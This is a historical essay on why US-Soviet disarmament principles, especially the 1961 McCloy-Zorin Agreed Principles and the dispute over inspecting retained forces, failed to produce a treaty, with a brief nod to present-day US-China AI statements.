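# Why arms control principles agreed between rivals often fail to become binding treaties

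## Disarmament talks before 1961 and the basic terms

Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons and armed forces. Arms control is a broader term that also includes agreements that make war less likely without changing arsenals. Rival states have often agreed on what disarmament should look like but failed to turn that agreement into law. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union, the leading powers on the two sides of the Cold War, agreed on eight principles for general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of all national armed forces and weapons except those needed for internal order and for a United Nations peace force. These principles did not lead to a disarmament treaty, but some others from the same decade, including a set on outer space, did become treaties. The contrast is relevant today because the United States and China have made public statements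 about advanced artificial intelligence without signing a treaty on it.

The negotiators of 1961 inherited fifteen years of failed talks. Much of what later divided them was already on the table in 1946.

### What each form of agreement obliges a state to do

A statement of principles, such as the 1961 text, records what governments think a negotiation should achieve and on what terms. It commits them only to negotiate along those lines, and that commitment is political, so a government that departs from the principles breaks its word without breaking the law.

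A UN General Assembly resolution on disarmament is only a recommendation, although it looks official because every member state has a vote and a large majority carries weight. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make binding decisions only on matters internal to the organisation, such as its budget. A government can therefore vote for a disarmament resolution and go on building weapons without breaching any obligation.

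In a political agreement, governments promise each other specific conduct but choose not to make the promise legally binding. The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France made one in August 1959, when they agreed to set up a ten-nation disarmament committee. The communist delegations walked out of the committee in June 1960 without breaking any legal obligation. A declaratory commitment is looser still. It is a public statement of what a state will or will not do, with no legal obligation and no agreed means of checking. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe something close to this, the de facto moratorium on nuclear tests that the three nuclear powers began in 1958. The Soviet Union violated no treaty when it resumed testing in 1961.

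A binding treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. After signing, each state must usually confirm its consent under its own constitution (in the United States, with the approval of two thirds of the Senate), and the treaty must then enter into force. A Soviet draft convention of June 1946 against atomic weapons, which Progress Publishers' *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (1986) reprints in translation, required states to destroy their atomic bombs within three months of its entry into force. It could enter into force only after the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories had ratified it, including all five of the Council's permanent members. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946), cabling home on the day of the proposal, mistakenly reported the deadline as three months from signature. The difference matters because,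 under the actual text, any permanent member could have signed the convention and then kept the duty to destroy bombs from taking effect by never ratifying it.

No police force enforces treaties either. But because a treaty is legally binding, a violation gives the other parties grounds to suspend their own obligations or end the treaty, and a state that wants to leave must do so openly.

### Verification and sequencing

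Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. In the 1957 *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, for example, the American negotiator Harold Stassen suggested to his Soviet counterpart that each side deliver listed weapons to depots, where international inspectors would confirm their arrival.

On-site inspection is verification by people or instruments on the inspected state's territory. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a form of it, with permanent control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields to warn of a surprise attack.

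National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other remote systems of its own that a state uses to check another state without entering it. They include seismographs that a government runs at home to detect foreign nuclear tests. Diplomats in the 1950s did not yet use the phrase, but they debated the method, and the American view was unfavourable. Stassen's memorandum rejected intelligence monitoring by individual states as an unsatisfactory way of carrying out an international agreement.

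Sequencing is the order in which the parties carry out their obligations and the conditions for moving to the next step. In the spring of 1955 the Western powers wanted inspectors in position before each stage of disarmament began, and wanted the next stage to depend on the inspectors' report, so a doubtful report could halt the whole programme. Soviet diplomats wanted the inspectors to take up their posts as each stage began, and each stage to follow the last on a fixed schedule of six to twelve months, so the cuts would continue even if the checks had gone badly.

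### From the Baruch Plan to the offer of May 1955

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for international control on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, beginning with uranium and thorium ore, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch thought this would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one in national hands would be enough to show a violation, without proof of what its owners intended.

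Baruch attached two conditions that the Soviet government would not accept. First, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and punishments were in place. Second, permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect violators, at least where atomic weapons were concerned. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission.

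Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with the draft convention already described. It reversed the order, so that states would renounce the bomb and destroy existing stocks first. The draft contained no system of inspection, only a duty on each state to pass laws punishing violators. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report from the end of July, describes Gromyko telling a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The Soviet position softened on paper in June 1947, when Soviet diplomats proposed an international commission with its own inspectors, periodic visits to atomic plants and special inspections when violations were suspected. Any punishment would still go through the Security Council, where it could be vetoed.

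At the end of 1946 the commission approved a report built on Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan died because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet records behind the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* give reason to doubt that a better order of steps would have saved it. In August 1945, before any of these talks, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. He approved adding international control to the Soviet position after Molotov, his foreign minister, reported that the Americans were attacking its absence. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin expected Truman to keep his. A recollection that old proves little by itself, but it fits the dates. If Gromyko was right, 1946 is a poor test of any theory about treaty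 design, since neither leader may have wanted the treaty.

In the talks of 1955, the two sides came close on substance. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were meeting in private in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. On 10 May the Soviet delegation accepted the Western ceilings on troops (1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France). It also accepted a single control body instead of two, and the Western timing for nuclear disarmament, on which Britain and France had offered a compromise three weeks earlier. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said "the whole thing looks too good to be true".

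Inspection remained unsettled. The Western text gave inspectors access to whatever they required for their duties, while the Soviet text limited them to agreed objects of control. In its paper, the Soviet government also conceded a point that Western governments had pressed for years, that a state could hide nuclear weapons where no inspector would find them. Premier Nikolai Bulganin said the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." The Soviet government still asked for complete nuclear disarmament, under a plan that included one-year stages, the closing of all overseas bases by the end of 1957, and a Security Council subject to the veto as the judge of violations.

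The Western powers adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May to wait for a summit in Geneva. President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies" there, mutual aerial inspection of the United States and the Soviet Union, and no Western leader returned to the disarmament terms their delegates had defended in the spring. On 6 September Stassen announced that the United States was placing a "reservation" on all its pre-summit positions, meaning it no longer supported them. He called for more research into the problems of control that the Soviet paper had raised.

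Progress Publishers, a Soviet state press, presents this as proof that the West never meant to disarm. Clemens and Griffiths, who wrote under contract to the US government, confirm the retreat but give a less sinister explanation. The United States was reviewing its whole disarmament policy from March 1955 to November 1956, so for most of that time its negotiators had no settled position to defend. It had also never endorsed the Anglo-French compromise on timing, although it had let its allies propose it and the Soviet Union had then accepted it.

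At its last session, in 1957, the subcommittee narrowed some disagreements over smaller measures. The session ended that August with a 90-minute Soviet speech attacking the Western powers, and the Soviet government then refused to take part in the subcommittee any longer.

### General and complete disarmament, 1959 to 1960

On 18 September 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. A declaration his government submitted with the speech set out three stages. In the first, the United States, the Soviet Union and China would cut their forces to 1.7 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. In the second, every state would disband its remaining troops and close its foreign bases. Nuclear weapons and missiles would be eliminated only in the third. The speech overshadowed a more cautious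 three-stage plan that Britain had offered the day before.

The declaration is most useful for its argument that inspection had to expand with disarmament and become complete only at the end. It held that while states distrusted each other and kept their arms, no government would let foreigners into its military plants, and a control body would simply collect intelligence. Once everyone had disarmed, states would have nothing to hide, and inspectors could go anywhere. This position is coherent and answers a real worry, but a hidden weapon is most dangerous once everyone else has disarmed, and the plan gave other states little means of finding one before then.

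The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1959) records that the Assembly adopted resolution 1378 without a vote on 20 November. *Consideration of general and complete disarmament* (1977), from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, notes that this was the first resolution in which the Assembly expressly adopted general and complete disarmament as a goal. The resolution called on governments to make every effort towards a solution and expressed the hope that they would work out detailed measures "in the shortest possible time". It did not settle the order of the cuts or the rights of inspectors, which helps to explain why every government could accept it.

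The Ten-Nation Committee, with five members from each bloc, met in Geneva on 15 March 1960 and disagreed on both questions from the start. Western delegates complained that the Soviet plan allowed inspection only after disarmament, and the communist delegates complained that the West wanted control first and disarmament later. The Soviet side also refused to let anyone verify the starting figures for each state's cuts. On timing, it again wanted each stage to follow the last automatically, while the West wanted to review progress after each one.

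In May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Sverdlovsk, and a summit in Paris collapsed. Moscow then revised its plan so that missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons would be destroyed in the first stage instead of the last, as France had favoured. It also moved the closing of foreign bases to the first stage. This was worse for the United States and Britain, which would have lost their main means of deterring an attack at the very start. The American delegate went home for new instructions, and the Western side told the Soviet delegation that new proposals would arrive within days. On 27 June, before they came, the Polish chairman refused to let Western delegates speak and declared the conference over, and the communist delegations left. Khrushchev wrote to the British prime minister that the West wanted controls only to spy for NATO, the Western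 military alliance.

### The military balance in 1961 and the cost of inspection

Khrushchev's complaint was propaganda, but it had some basis in the military balance. According to *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), the United States held a commanding lead in medium- and long-range bombers throughout these years. Many Americans had feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The only time Moscow may have had more intercontinental missiles on launchers was late 1959 and early 1960, and even then American bombers could deliver a far heavier attack than the Soviet Union could. By early 1961 both governments could probably see that the United States would soon build a vastly superior missile force. The first submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles had entered service the previous November, and overseas bases further extended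 American reach.

Soviet military strength lay on land and in Europe. The Soviet armed forces numbered about 3 million in mid-1961, the fewest since the cuts of the 1950s began, and most served in the ground forces. They could not easily go overseas, but they could threaten Western Europe by land, and large numbers of Soviet bombers and missiles were also within range of it. Khrushchev told an American journalist that Britain, France and Italy were in effect hostages against a war. An American government that gave up its nuclear weapons or its bases early in a disarmament programme would therefore leave its allies facing the Soviet army.

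Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Moscow, expecting no immediate war, settled for a small nuclear force and relied on its political effect. They infer this without access to Soviet archives. If they are right, Moscow relied largely on secrecy to make up for its small numbers. Inspectors would have ended the bluff by revealing how few long-range missiles it had. They would also have revealed where the missiles stood, which might have let an enemy destroy them in a first strike. Inspection was much less dangerous for a large force spread over bombers, silos and submarines, and Washington was publishing estimates of its own strength anyway. Political scientists now call this problem the transparency-security trade-off: inspection that can reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state easier to attack.

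For the United States, disarming without inspection was the greater danger. When Moscow proposed in 1957 that both sides cut their armaments by 15 per cent, Stassen explained that the United States did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had, so it could not know what 15 per cent of them would be. Suppose a state owns 1,000 bombers but declares only 800. It scraps 120 in front of witnesses, which is 15 per cent of the declared figure, and keeps 880, 80 more than it declared. An inspector who is allowed to watch the scrapping but not to search for the remaining bombers will report full compliance.

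The United States also had limits on how much inspection it would accept. When Soviet negotiators proposed a first aerial inspection zone across the Far East and North America that same spring, Stassen objected that it covered 77 per cent of the United States, including nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases, compared with 32 per cent of the Soviet Union, most of it thinly developed. Secrecy also served Moscow less well than its leaders may have hoped. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it fed American fears of a bomber gap and then a missile gap, neither of which existed, and that those fears drove the American build-up.

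## The 1961 Agreed Principles and the clause left out

After the walkout of June 1960, the two governments had no forum for disarmament talks and no agreed terms for resuming them. On 30 March 1961 they told the UN General Assembly that they would exchange views on both. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, represented the United States. In 1946 he had served on the State Department committee whose report Baruch drew on for his plan. His Soviet counterpart was Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative at the UN, whose 90-minute speech had wrecked the 1957 talks. They met in Washington from 19 to 30 June, in Moscow from 17 to 29 July, and in New York from 6 to 19 September. They produced a statement that historians often call the McCloy-Zorin Accords.

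### Washington and Moscow, June and July

McCloy wanted to settle quickly who would attend a new conference and on what general terms. In his opening draft, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, he asked only for "the widest possible area of agreement" on measures leading towards "controlled universal disarmament". Zorin wanted to discuss the disarmament programme first and the conference's membership afterwards.

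By the last Washington session they had found two substantive disputes, which the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30* sets out. Zorin wanted a single treaty covering the whole of disarmament. McCloy was willing to work on one, but he also wanted to carry out individual measures as soon as governments agreed on them. They also disagreed about deadlines. The United States would accept a time limit for each measure, and Zorin asked why it would not add the limits up and set one for the whole programme. He repeated a standing Soviet offer to accept any controls the Americans wanted if they accepted the Soviet programme. The offer carried little risk for Moscow, because its programme would close American bases and scrap American bombers in the first stage, which Washington had already refused to consider.

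The Moscow round took place during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would, in his view, end the Western powers' occupation rights in West Berlin. He received McCloy in the Caucasus on 26 and 27 July. On the first day, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he mentioned that Soviet scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and needed test explosions to develop it. He had told them that the Americans might test first, which would help them. By the next morning he had read a speech by Kennedy asking for more money and troops to defend the Western position in Berlin, and he called it an ultimatum. Thompson (1961), in *Telegram 308 from Moscow, July 28*, estimated that ninety per cent of the conversation was about Berlin.

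The rest of the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) is the clearest private statement of the Soviet view of inspection from that summer. Khrushchev repeats the argument of his 1959 declaration that monitoring before disarmament "would be nothing other than intelligence", and adds that the Americans might lose interest in disarming once they saw what the Soviet Union had. He wanted each stage of disarmament to have its own monitoring, limited to that stage's cuts. Inspectors could stand at ports, airfields and railway junctions, but they could not approach Soviet missiles while the United States kept bases abroad. Once everyone had disarmed, no state could veto a visit. He wanted equal control by communist, Western and neutral states, the "troika", only for the command of an international armed force.

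As McCloy left, Khrushchev told him that Zorin would give him a Soviet draft of principles on the plane. In a cable quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American embassy warned Washington that the draft "undercuts our argument that Sovs have blocked way to multilateral negotiations". Ambassador Thompson asked permission to propose two wording changes. One gave every measure and stage its own time limit, and the other required control strict enough to provide "firm assurance" that states were keeping their obligations. Both appeared in the final text almost unchanged. Secretary of State Dean Rusk doubted that more talks would produce an agreement, and McCloy asked Zorin for a recess.

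### New York, September

Relations were worse when the talks resumed. East Germany had built a wall through Berlin in August, and on 1 September the Soviet Union had begun testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again. The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September.

On 14 September McCloy presented a revised American draft. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961) records that Zorin still wanted a single treaty, a reference to foreign bases, a deadline for the whole programme and a troika to run the international force. Two days later, in its *Telegram 566 to USUN, September 16*, the Department was planning for the General Assembly on the assumption that the talks would fail. But on 18 September Zorin accepted the entire American draft except for one sentence in paragraph 6.

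### The eight principles

Valerian Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American representative at the UN, sent the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* to the General Assembly on 20 September 1961. The two governments recommended the principles as a basis for future negotiations and called on other states to cooperate on those terms.

Principle 1 set general and complete disarmament and reliable procedures for settling disputes peacefully as goals. This committed the United States to more than McCloy's June draft had. Negotiators still had to decide what those procedures would be.

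**Principle 2** let states keep only the non-nuclear arms and forces they needed for internal order, and required them to supply troops for a UN peace force. The word "non-nuclear" did not appear in the American draft of 2 September. The size of each state's police forces and the weapons they could carry remained undecided. When Zorin complained that the American text did not mention "small arms", McCloy replied that nobody had defined the term, which could cover anything from squirt guns in Berlin to tanks in Hungary.

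Principle 3 listed what the programme had to abolish: armed forces and their bases, all stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, all means of delivering them, military training and planning institutions, and military spending. The list covered all bases, as McCloy preferred, rather than singling out foreign ones. It gave no order of abolition, so each side could propose abolishing the other's most valuable weapons first, and both largely did this in their draft treaties of 1962.

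**Principle 4**, on stages, combined a Soviet idea with an American one. The parties would disarm in an agreed sequence, completing each measure and stage "within specified time limits". They would move to the next stage only after a review and a decision that they had carried out and verified every measure in the previous one. Any extra verification required for the next stage also had to be, "when appropriate, ready to operate". Clemens and Griffiths point out that Moscow thereby gave up its demand for automatic transition.

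But the deadline and the decision can conflict. For example, when a three-year first stage ends, one government may say that the inspectors have not finished. If the deadline prevails, the cuts continue on doubtful evidence, but if the decision prevails, a government with real or pretended doubts can hold up the programme indefinitely. McCloy and Zorin did not settle which should prevail, who would make the decision, or by what majority. The American draft of 2 September had also required the parties to have "agreed" on the next stage's verification arrangements, but the final text omits that word.

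**Principle 5** required balance, so that at no stage could any state or group of states "gain military advantage". Nobody could object to this, but there was no way to measure it. A state with many troops and few bombers cannot easily compare its losses with those of a state with the opposite mix. Zorin soon used the principle against the United States. In a debate on 15 November, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961), he attacked the first stage of a new American plan because it cut nuclear delivery vehicles and did not mention foreign bases. He said the Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles and had no foreign bases, so the plan would weaken its main defence and leave American bases intact. The claim to a lead was wrong, since by then the United States was ahead in both long-range bombers and long-range missiles. But his argument did not depend on that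 claim, because either government could cite principle 5 against any early cut in the forces it relied on most.

**Principle 6** put all disarmament measures under "strict and effective international control" from beginning to end. Inspectors from an International Disarmament Organization would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places". On paper this removed one of the obstacles of 1946, when the Soviet government had insisted on its veto, but the concession was smaller than it appears. Baruch had wanted to stop the veto from protecting a state caught cheating, whereas principle 6 covered only access, not punishment. Khrushchev had also told McCloy in July that he wanted no veto over inspection under complete disarmament.

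The qualifications mattered more. Inspectors would have access "as necessary for the purpose of effective verification", and the extent of control would depend on the disarmament measures in each stage. A Soviet official could read this as access to any place where a state was destroying missiles, while an American could take it to cover any place where a state might be keeping missiles.

Principle 7 called for stronger institutions for keeping the peace, including a UN force able to "deter or suppress any threat or use of arms". The final text did not specify who would command the force. McCloy had told Zorin that putting a troika in command would bring the veto into the UN's own army.

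Principle 8 dealt with the June dispute over a single treaty. States were to work without interruption until they had agreed on the total programme. Meanwhile they were to seek early agreement on individual measures, provided that these did not prejudice the total programme and would "facilitate and form part of" it. This allowed the partial measures McCloy wanted, but the condition let Zorin object to almost any of them. By November he was objecting to a nuclear test ban and an end to the production of bomb material, which Kennedy had proposed. He said these could come only as part of the full programme, although states could carry out the measures on a Soviet list, including a freeze on military budgets and a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, without waiting for general disarmament. Stevenson answered that a draft test-ban treaty already existed and that his government would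 sign it at once.

### The sentence removed from principle 6

Under the sentence that Zorin rejected, verification would have had to ensure both that agreed limitations or reductions took place and that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". Retained forces are the troops and weapons a state may still hold at a given point in a disarmament programme.

McCloy agreed to drop the sentence but wrote to Zorin on 20 September to record the American position. He called the point "a key element in the United States position" and maintained that control had to cover the forces each state kept as well as those it gave up. Zorin replied the same day that the Soviet Union accepted control over disarmament but, according to Clemens and Griffiths, explicitly refused "inspection over armaments".

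Both governments explained their positions more fully in the November debate. Zorin told the committee that inspectors should be able to go wherever their duties required, without any veto, but that their duties ended with the weapons a state was giving up. He said that inspecting the weapons it kept would amount to "a legalized espionage system" and give an advantage to states with aggressive intentions. He complained that the American plan would cut each side to 2.1 million men in its first stage and in return open all their remaining forces and their atomic industries to inspection.

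Stevenson replied that there was no point in watching a state destroy a weapon without a guarantee that it was not building two more. The inspectors might see only obsolete equipment destroyed. Under the Soviet rule, he said, states "would disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private".

Suppose two states each declare 1,000 missiles and agree to destroy 300 of them in the first stage. One is honest, and the other has hidden 200 more. Inspectors watch both states destroy 300 and correctly report that they did so. The honest state now has 700 missiles and the other has 900, though its declared figure is also 700.

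| Declared missiles left in each state | Honest state holds | Cheating state holds | Cheating state's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20 per cent |
| 700 | 700 | 900 | 29 per cent |
| 350 | 350 | 550 | 57 per cent |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | a monopoly |

The number of hidden missiles stays the same, but they matter more with every cut. Cutting to zero therefore requires much better inspection than stopping at 700. The table also leaves out anything new the cheating state might build, which was Stevenson's other worry.

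The missing sentence would have entitled inspectors to check for the 200 missiles, though it would not have guaranteed that they found them. Using that right would have run into the transparency-security trade-off. To confirm that 700 missiles remained, inspectors would have had to learn where they were, and to rule out others, they would have had to enter places where the state said it had none. Stevenson was therefore right that destroying weapons proves nothing about hidden ones, but so was Zorin when he said that looking for hidden weapons exposes the rest. Later inspection proposals tried to reduce this problem, but in 1961 the negotiators left the issue out of the text.

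### Why both governments agreed

In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Arthur Dean, his colleague in the talks, recommended on 18 September that Kennedy accept the deletion. They conceded that others could portray an agreement on principles as more meaningful than it was. But they argued that Zorin had accepted all but one sentence, so a refusal would make the United States look as though it was "seeking a pretext to avoid agreement". It would also be inconsistent, because the United States had said all along that it would negotiate without any agreed principles. And the Soviet side was willing to reserve the question for later, without prejudice to either position.

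They proposed to protect the American position by restating it in a memorandum filed with the UN, McCloy's letter to Zorin, the new American disarmament plan, and speeches in the General Assembly. They also asked officials to tell the press that the statement was "a fairly limited step". The next afternoon, Rusk told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, by telephone that they could live with the proposal but that it needed careful explanation. "It is not a disarmament agreement or plan", he said.

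Propaganda played a large part in this. Rusk's instructions for the New York round, the State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*, said that continuing the talks would help "maintain our posture of reasonableness". They described the Soviet Union as being in "a highly vulnerable propaganda position", and warned that with Berlin and the nuclear tests in the background, an agreement on principles would be "a sham rather than reality". McCloy (1961) was more cautious about exploiting the tests and advised letting neutral states take the lead, because the effect of the Soviet action might shrink "if we seek too obviously to capitalize upon it". Yet he and Dean listed a propaganda gain among their reasons for accepting the deletion, since agreement would "break Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament" and give the idea "a distinctly American twist".

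Even so, the State Department told the US mission in New York, in *Telegram 913 to USUN, October 13*, that it did not want the agreement played up in debate and was inclined against a joint resolution with the Soviet Union. It feared an "illusory impression" of wider agreement while the Berlin crisis continued. This suggests that the Americans mainly wanted to avoid blame for a refusal. The press had already given the statement more weight than they intended. In *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks*, NZPA-Reuter reported on 21 September that diplomats were treating it as a major breakthrough, though the report opened with the two governments' failure to agree on how to resume talks or who should take part.

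There is also evidence that the American interest in disarmament was more than a pose. *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy, August 11* (McCloy, 1961) described months of work on the new disarmament plan by outside task forces, government departments and four allies. The Defense Department was still arguing that cuts in missiles and bombers should be tied to simultaneous cuts in troops and conventional arms. Officials would probably not have done this work on a plan they never expected to negotiate. McCloy did, however, urge Kennedy to present the plan himself in a major speech to the General Assembly, which he did on 25 September.

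Soviet motives are harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly timing and public conduct. Less than three weeks after the Soviet tests had begun, Zorin gave up several demands in four days, though he had just repeated them. That fits a government trying to repair its reputation. In November he praised the statement for recognising the need for general and complete disarmament, which Khrushchev had championed since 1959. But the Soviet refusal to allow inspection of retained forces was not just for public effect, since Khrushchev had made the same argument to McCloy in private in July.

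The propaganda motive explains why both governments wanted a statement that September and why neither let the talks fail over inspection. Either government might still have accepted a disarmament treaty on its own terms, but the two sides' terms were far apart, and the statement did not bring them closer.

### The General Assembly's endorsement

The two governments still had to agree on a negotiating body. On 28 November the General Assembly, on India's initiative, urged them to do so before the session ended. They settled on the ten members of the 1960 committee and eight more states outside the two alliances: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. They then presented a joint resolution, despite Washington's doubts in October.

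The United Nations' *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961) records the speeches of 13 December. Stevenson said that the United States had dropped the sentence on retained forces solely to help negotiations resume, and that its position had not changed. Zorin acknowledged that the two sides had not agreed on "the very important question of control", but thought it better to stress what united them. The committee approved the resolution by acclamation.

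The full Assembly adopted it without a vote on 20 December 1961, as resolution 1722 (XVI). The Assembly welcomed the joint statement, recommended that negotiations on general and complete disarmament "should be based upon those principles", and endorsed the eighteen-member committee. It asked the committee to start work with the utmost urgency and to report on its progress by 1 June 1962.

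## The 1962 draft treaties and the dispute over the order of disarmament

The new committee opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962 with seventeen of its eighteen members, because France refused to attend. Zorin and the American delegate, Arthur Dean, were its permanent co-chairmen. On 15 March the Soviet delegation submitted a draft treaty of 48 articles on general and complete disarmament. On 18 April the American delegation submitted an Outline of Basic Provisions, which expanded the plan Kennedy had presented the previous September and left much of the detail to annexes not yet written. Both texts repeated whole phrases from the Agreed Principles, but they differed on which weapons states should give up first.

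### The two programmes

The Soviet draft is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Report to the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (1962). The American outline, with two amendments from August, is in the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962). Brackets in the table show the main Soviet changes up to September 1962, which Progress Publishers reprints as notes to the draft.

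| | Soviet draft | US outline |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 15 months (18) | 3 years |
| Second stage | 15 months (24) | 3 years |
| Third stage | 1 year | An agreed period, "as promptly as possible" |
| Soviet and US troops after stage one | 1.7 million each (1.9 million) | 2.1 million each |
| Soviet and US troops after stage two | 1 million each | 1.05 million each |
| Nuclear delivery vehicles | All destroyed in stage one (a few missiles kept until the end of stage two) | 30 per cent cut in stage one, half the remainder in stage two, the rest in stage three |
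| Nuclear weapons | All destroyed in stage two | No new bomb material from stage one, cuts in stage two, abolition in stage three |
| Foreign bases | All closed in stage one | Agreed bases, at home or abroad, closed in stage two, the rest in stage three |
| Peacekeeping | National units on call to the Security Council from the start | A UN Peace Force from the first year of stage two |

The Soviet timetable allowed six months to set up the International Disarmament Organization and 42 months for the three stages, four years in all. The September amendments raised the total to five years. The American timetable had no final date, because the length of the third stage had yet to be negotiated.

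The troop ceilings were further apart than they look, because the Soviet figures included civilian employees of the armed forces, while the American figures covered only full-time uniformed personnel. An army of 1.7 million under the Soviet counting rule would therefore have had fewer than 1.7 million soldiers.

In the first stage of the Soviet draft, states would destroy every missile that could carry a nuclear weapon, whatever its range, and every aircraft, surface warship and artillery piece that could deliver one. They would also scrap all their submarines, including those that carried no nuclear weapons. Until the last delivery vehicle was gone, no warship could leave its own territorial waters. Troops stationed abroad would return home at the same time. The draft also cancelled all existing rights to foreign bases and banned new ones, which would have removed much of the physical basis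 of NATO.

The American outline sorted major weapons into ten categories, from heavy bombers and long-range missiles to tanks, artillery and warships. Each type within a category, such as the B-52 bomber or the Polaris missile, would be cut by the same percentage. A country with 100 weapons of one type would destroy ten a year for three years and have 70 at the end of the first stage. In the second stage it would destroy half of those and have 35. A country that joined only at the second stage would cut 65 per cent at once, so it would also keep 35 out of 100.

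The April version of the outline allowed limited production during the first stage if a government destroyed an extra weapon in the same category for each one it built. A government could therefore have replaced old missiles with a newer type. An American amendment of 6 August prevented this by requiring each replacement to be of the same type as the weapon destroyed, and by banning the testing and production of new types.

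The outline was slower on nuclear weapons themselves. In the first stage the two powers would stop making fissile material for bombs and transfer an agreed amount of uranium to other uses, but they would not have to dismantle any bombs. In the second stage they would reduce their stocks to "minimum levels", by percentages still to be agreed.

The Soviet draft required states to make peacekeeping forces available to the Security Council, where the veto applied. These forces would stay at home under their own national commanders until the Council called on them. After complete disarmament, police units would replace them, under a joint command of communist, Western and neutral states that could act only if all three groups agreed. The American outline called for a UN force that would eventually be so strong that "no state could challenge it", but left its command to a later agreement. Under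 either plan, governments would have begun to disarm without knowing whether the UN could protect them.

### Equal cuts and equal forces

Both drafts included the time limits and end-of-stage decisions in principle 4, although the American draft set no limit for the third stage. Both sides could also argue that their drafts met principle 5, which ruled out any military advantage. Soviet diplomats could argue that their first stage would leave the two sides equal, with no delivery vehicles, and the Americans could argue that under theirs both sides would give up the same share of what they had.

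These ideas of balance favour different countries. Suppose one country has 200 long-range missiles and its rival has 100. Under the American percentages, they would have 140 and 70 after the first stage, and 70 and 35 after the second. The gap would shrink from 100 missiles to 35, but the stronger country would still have twice as many as its rival. Under the original Soviet draft, both would have none after fifteen months, so the stronger country would lose its lead.

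In the spring of 1964 the Romanian delegate, Dumitrescu, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that a percentage cut would preserve whatever strategic advantage its sponsors thought they had. Burns of Canada had replied that such a cut would not increase any advantage. Both were right, and the Agreed Principles left open whether an existing lead was an advantage to be removed or part of the balance to be kept.

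The order of the cuts affected security as much as their size did. After the first stage of the Soviet draft, the United States would have had no bombers, missiles, submarines or foreign bases, and its troops would have returned across the Atlantic. The Soviet Union would also have lost its missiles and bombers and withdrawn from Eastern Europe. But its remaining soldiers could have reached Western Europe by land, while American reinforcements would have had to cross an ocean, and American nuclear weapons could no longer have offset the Soviet army.

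The timing of the Soviet draft created a further danger, because it abolished delivery vehicles in the first stage but nuclear weapons only in the second. In between, both powers would lawfully have held stocks of bombs. Andrei Gromyko, by now the Soviet foreign minister, said that these would lie in depots "like worthless stuff". That was true only if nobody had hidden any missiles or aircraft. A government that had hidden some could have used them to deliver its bombs at once, and its rival would have had no way to retaliate.

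At the end of the American draft's three-year first stage, the United States would still have had 70 per cent of its bombers and missiles and all of its overseas bases. Its allies would have been about as safe as before. The Soviet Union would have faced the same American lead in long-range weapons and the same bases, and it would have opened part of its territory to inspectors who could check the forces it kept. If it depended on secrecy to protect a small missile force, it would have been less safe than before.

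The Soviet order also had a serious argument in its favour. The Bulgarian delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in 1964 that removing the danger of nuclear war required "radical measures at the very beginning". A programme that left most nuclear weapons in service for three years, and could then stall, would leave that danger largely in place. The United States answered that nuclear weapons prevented war while disarmament was under way. The two governments were in effect disagreeing about whether deterrence worked, which no wording of principle 5 could have settled.

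### Who could stop the next stage

Principle 4 had left open who would decide that a stage was complete. The Soviet draft gave this decision to the International Disarmament Organization. Its main body would be a Control Council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and elected states, with all three groups of countries represented. Substantive decisions would need a two-thirds majority, and no country would have a veto.

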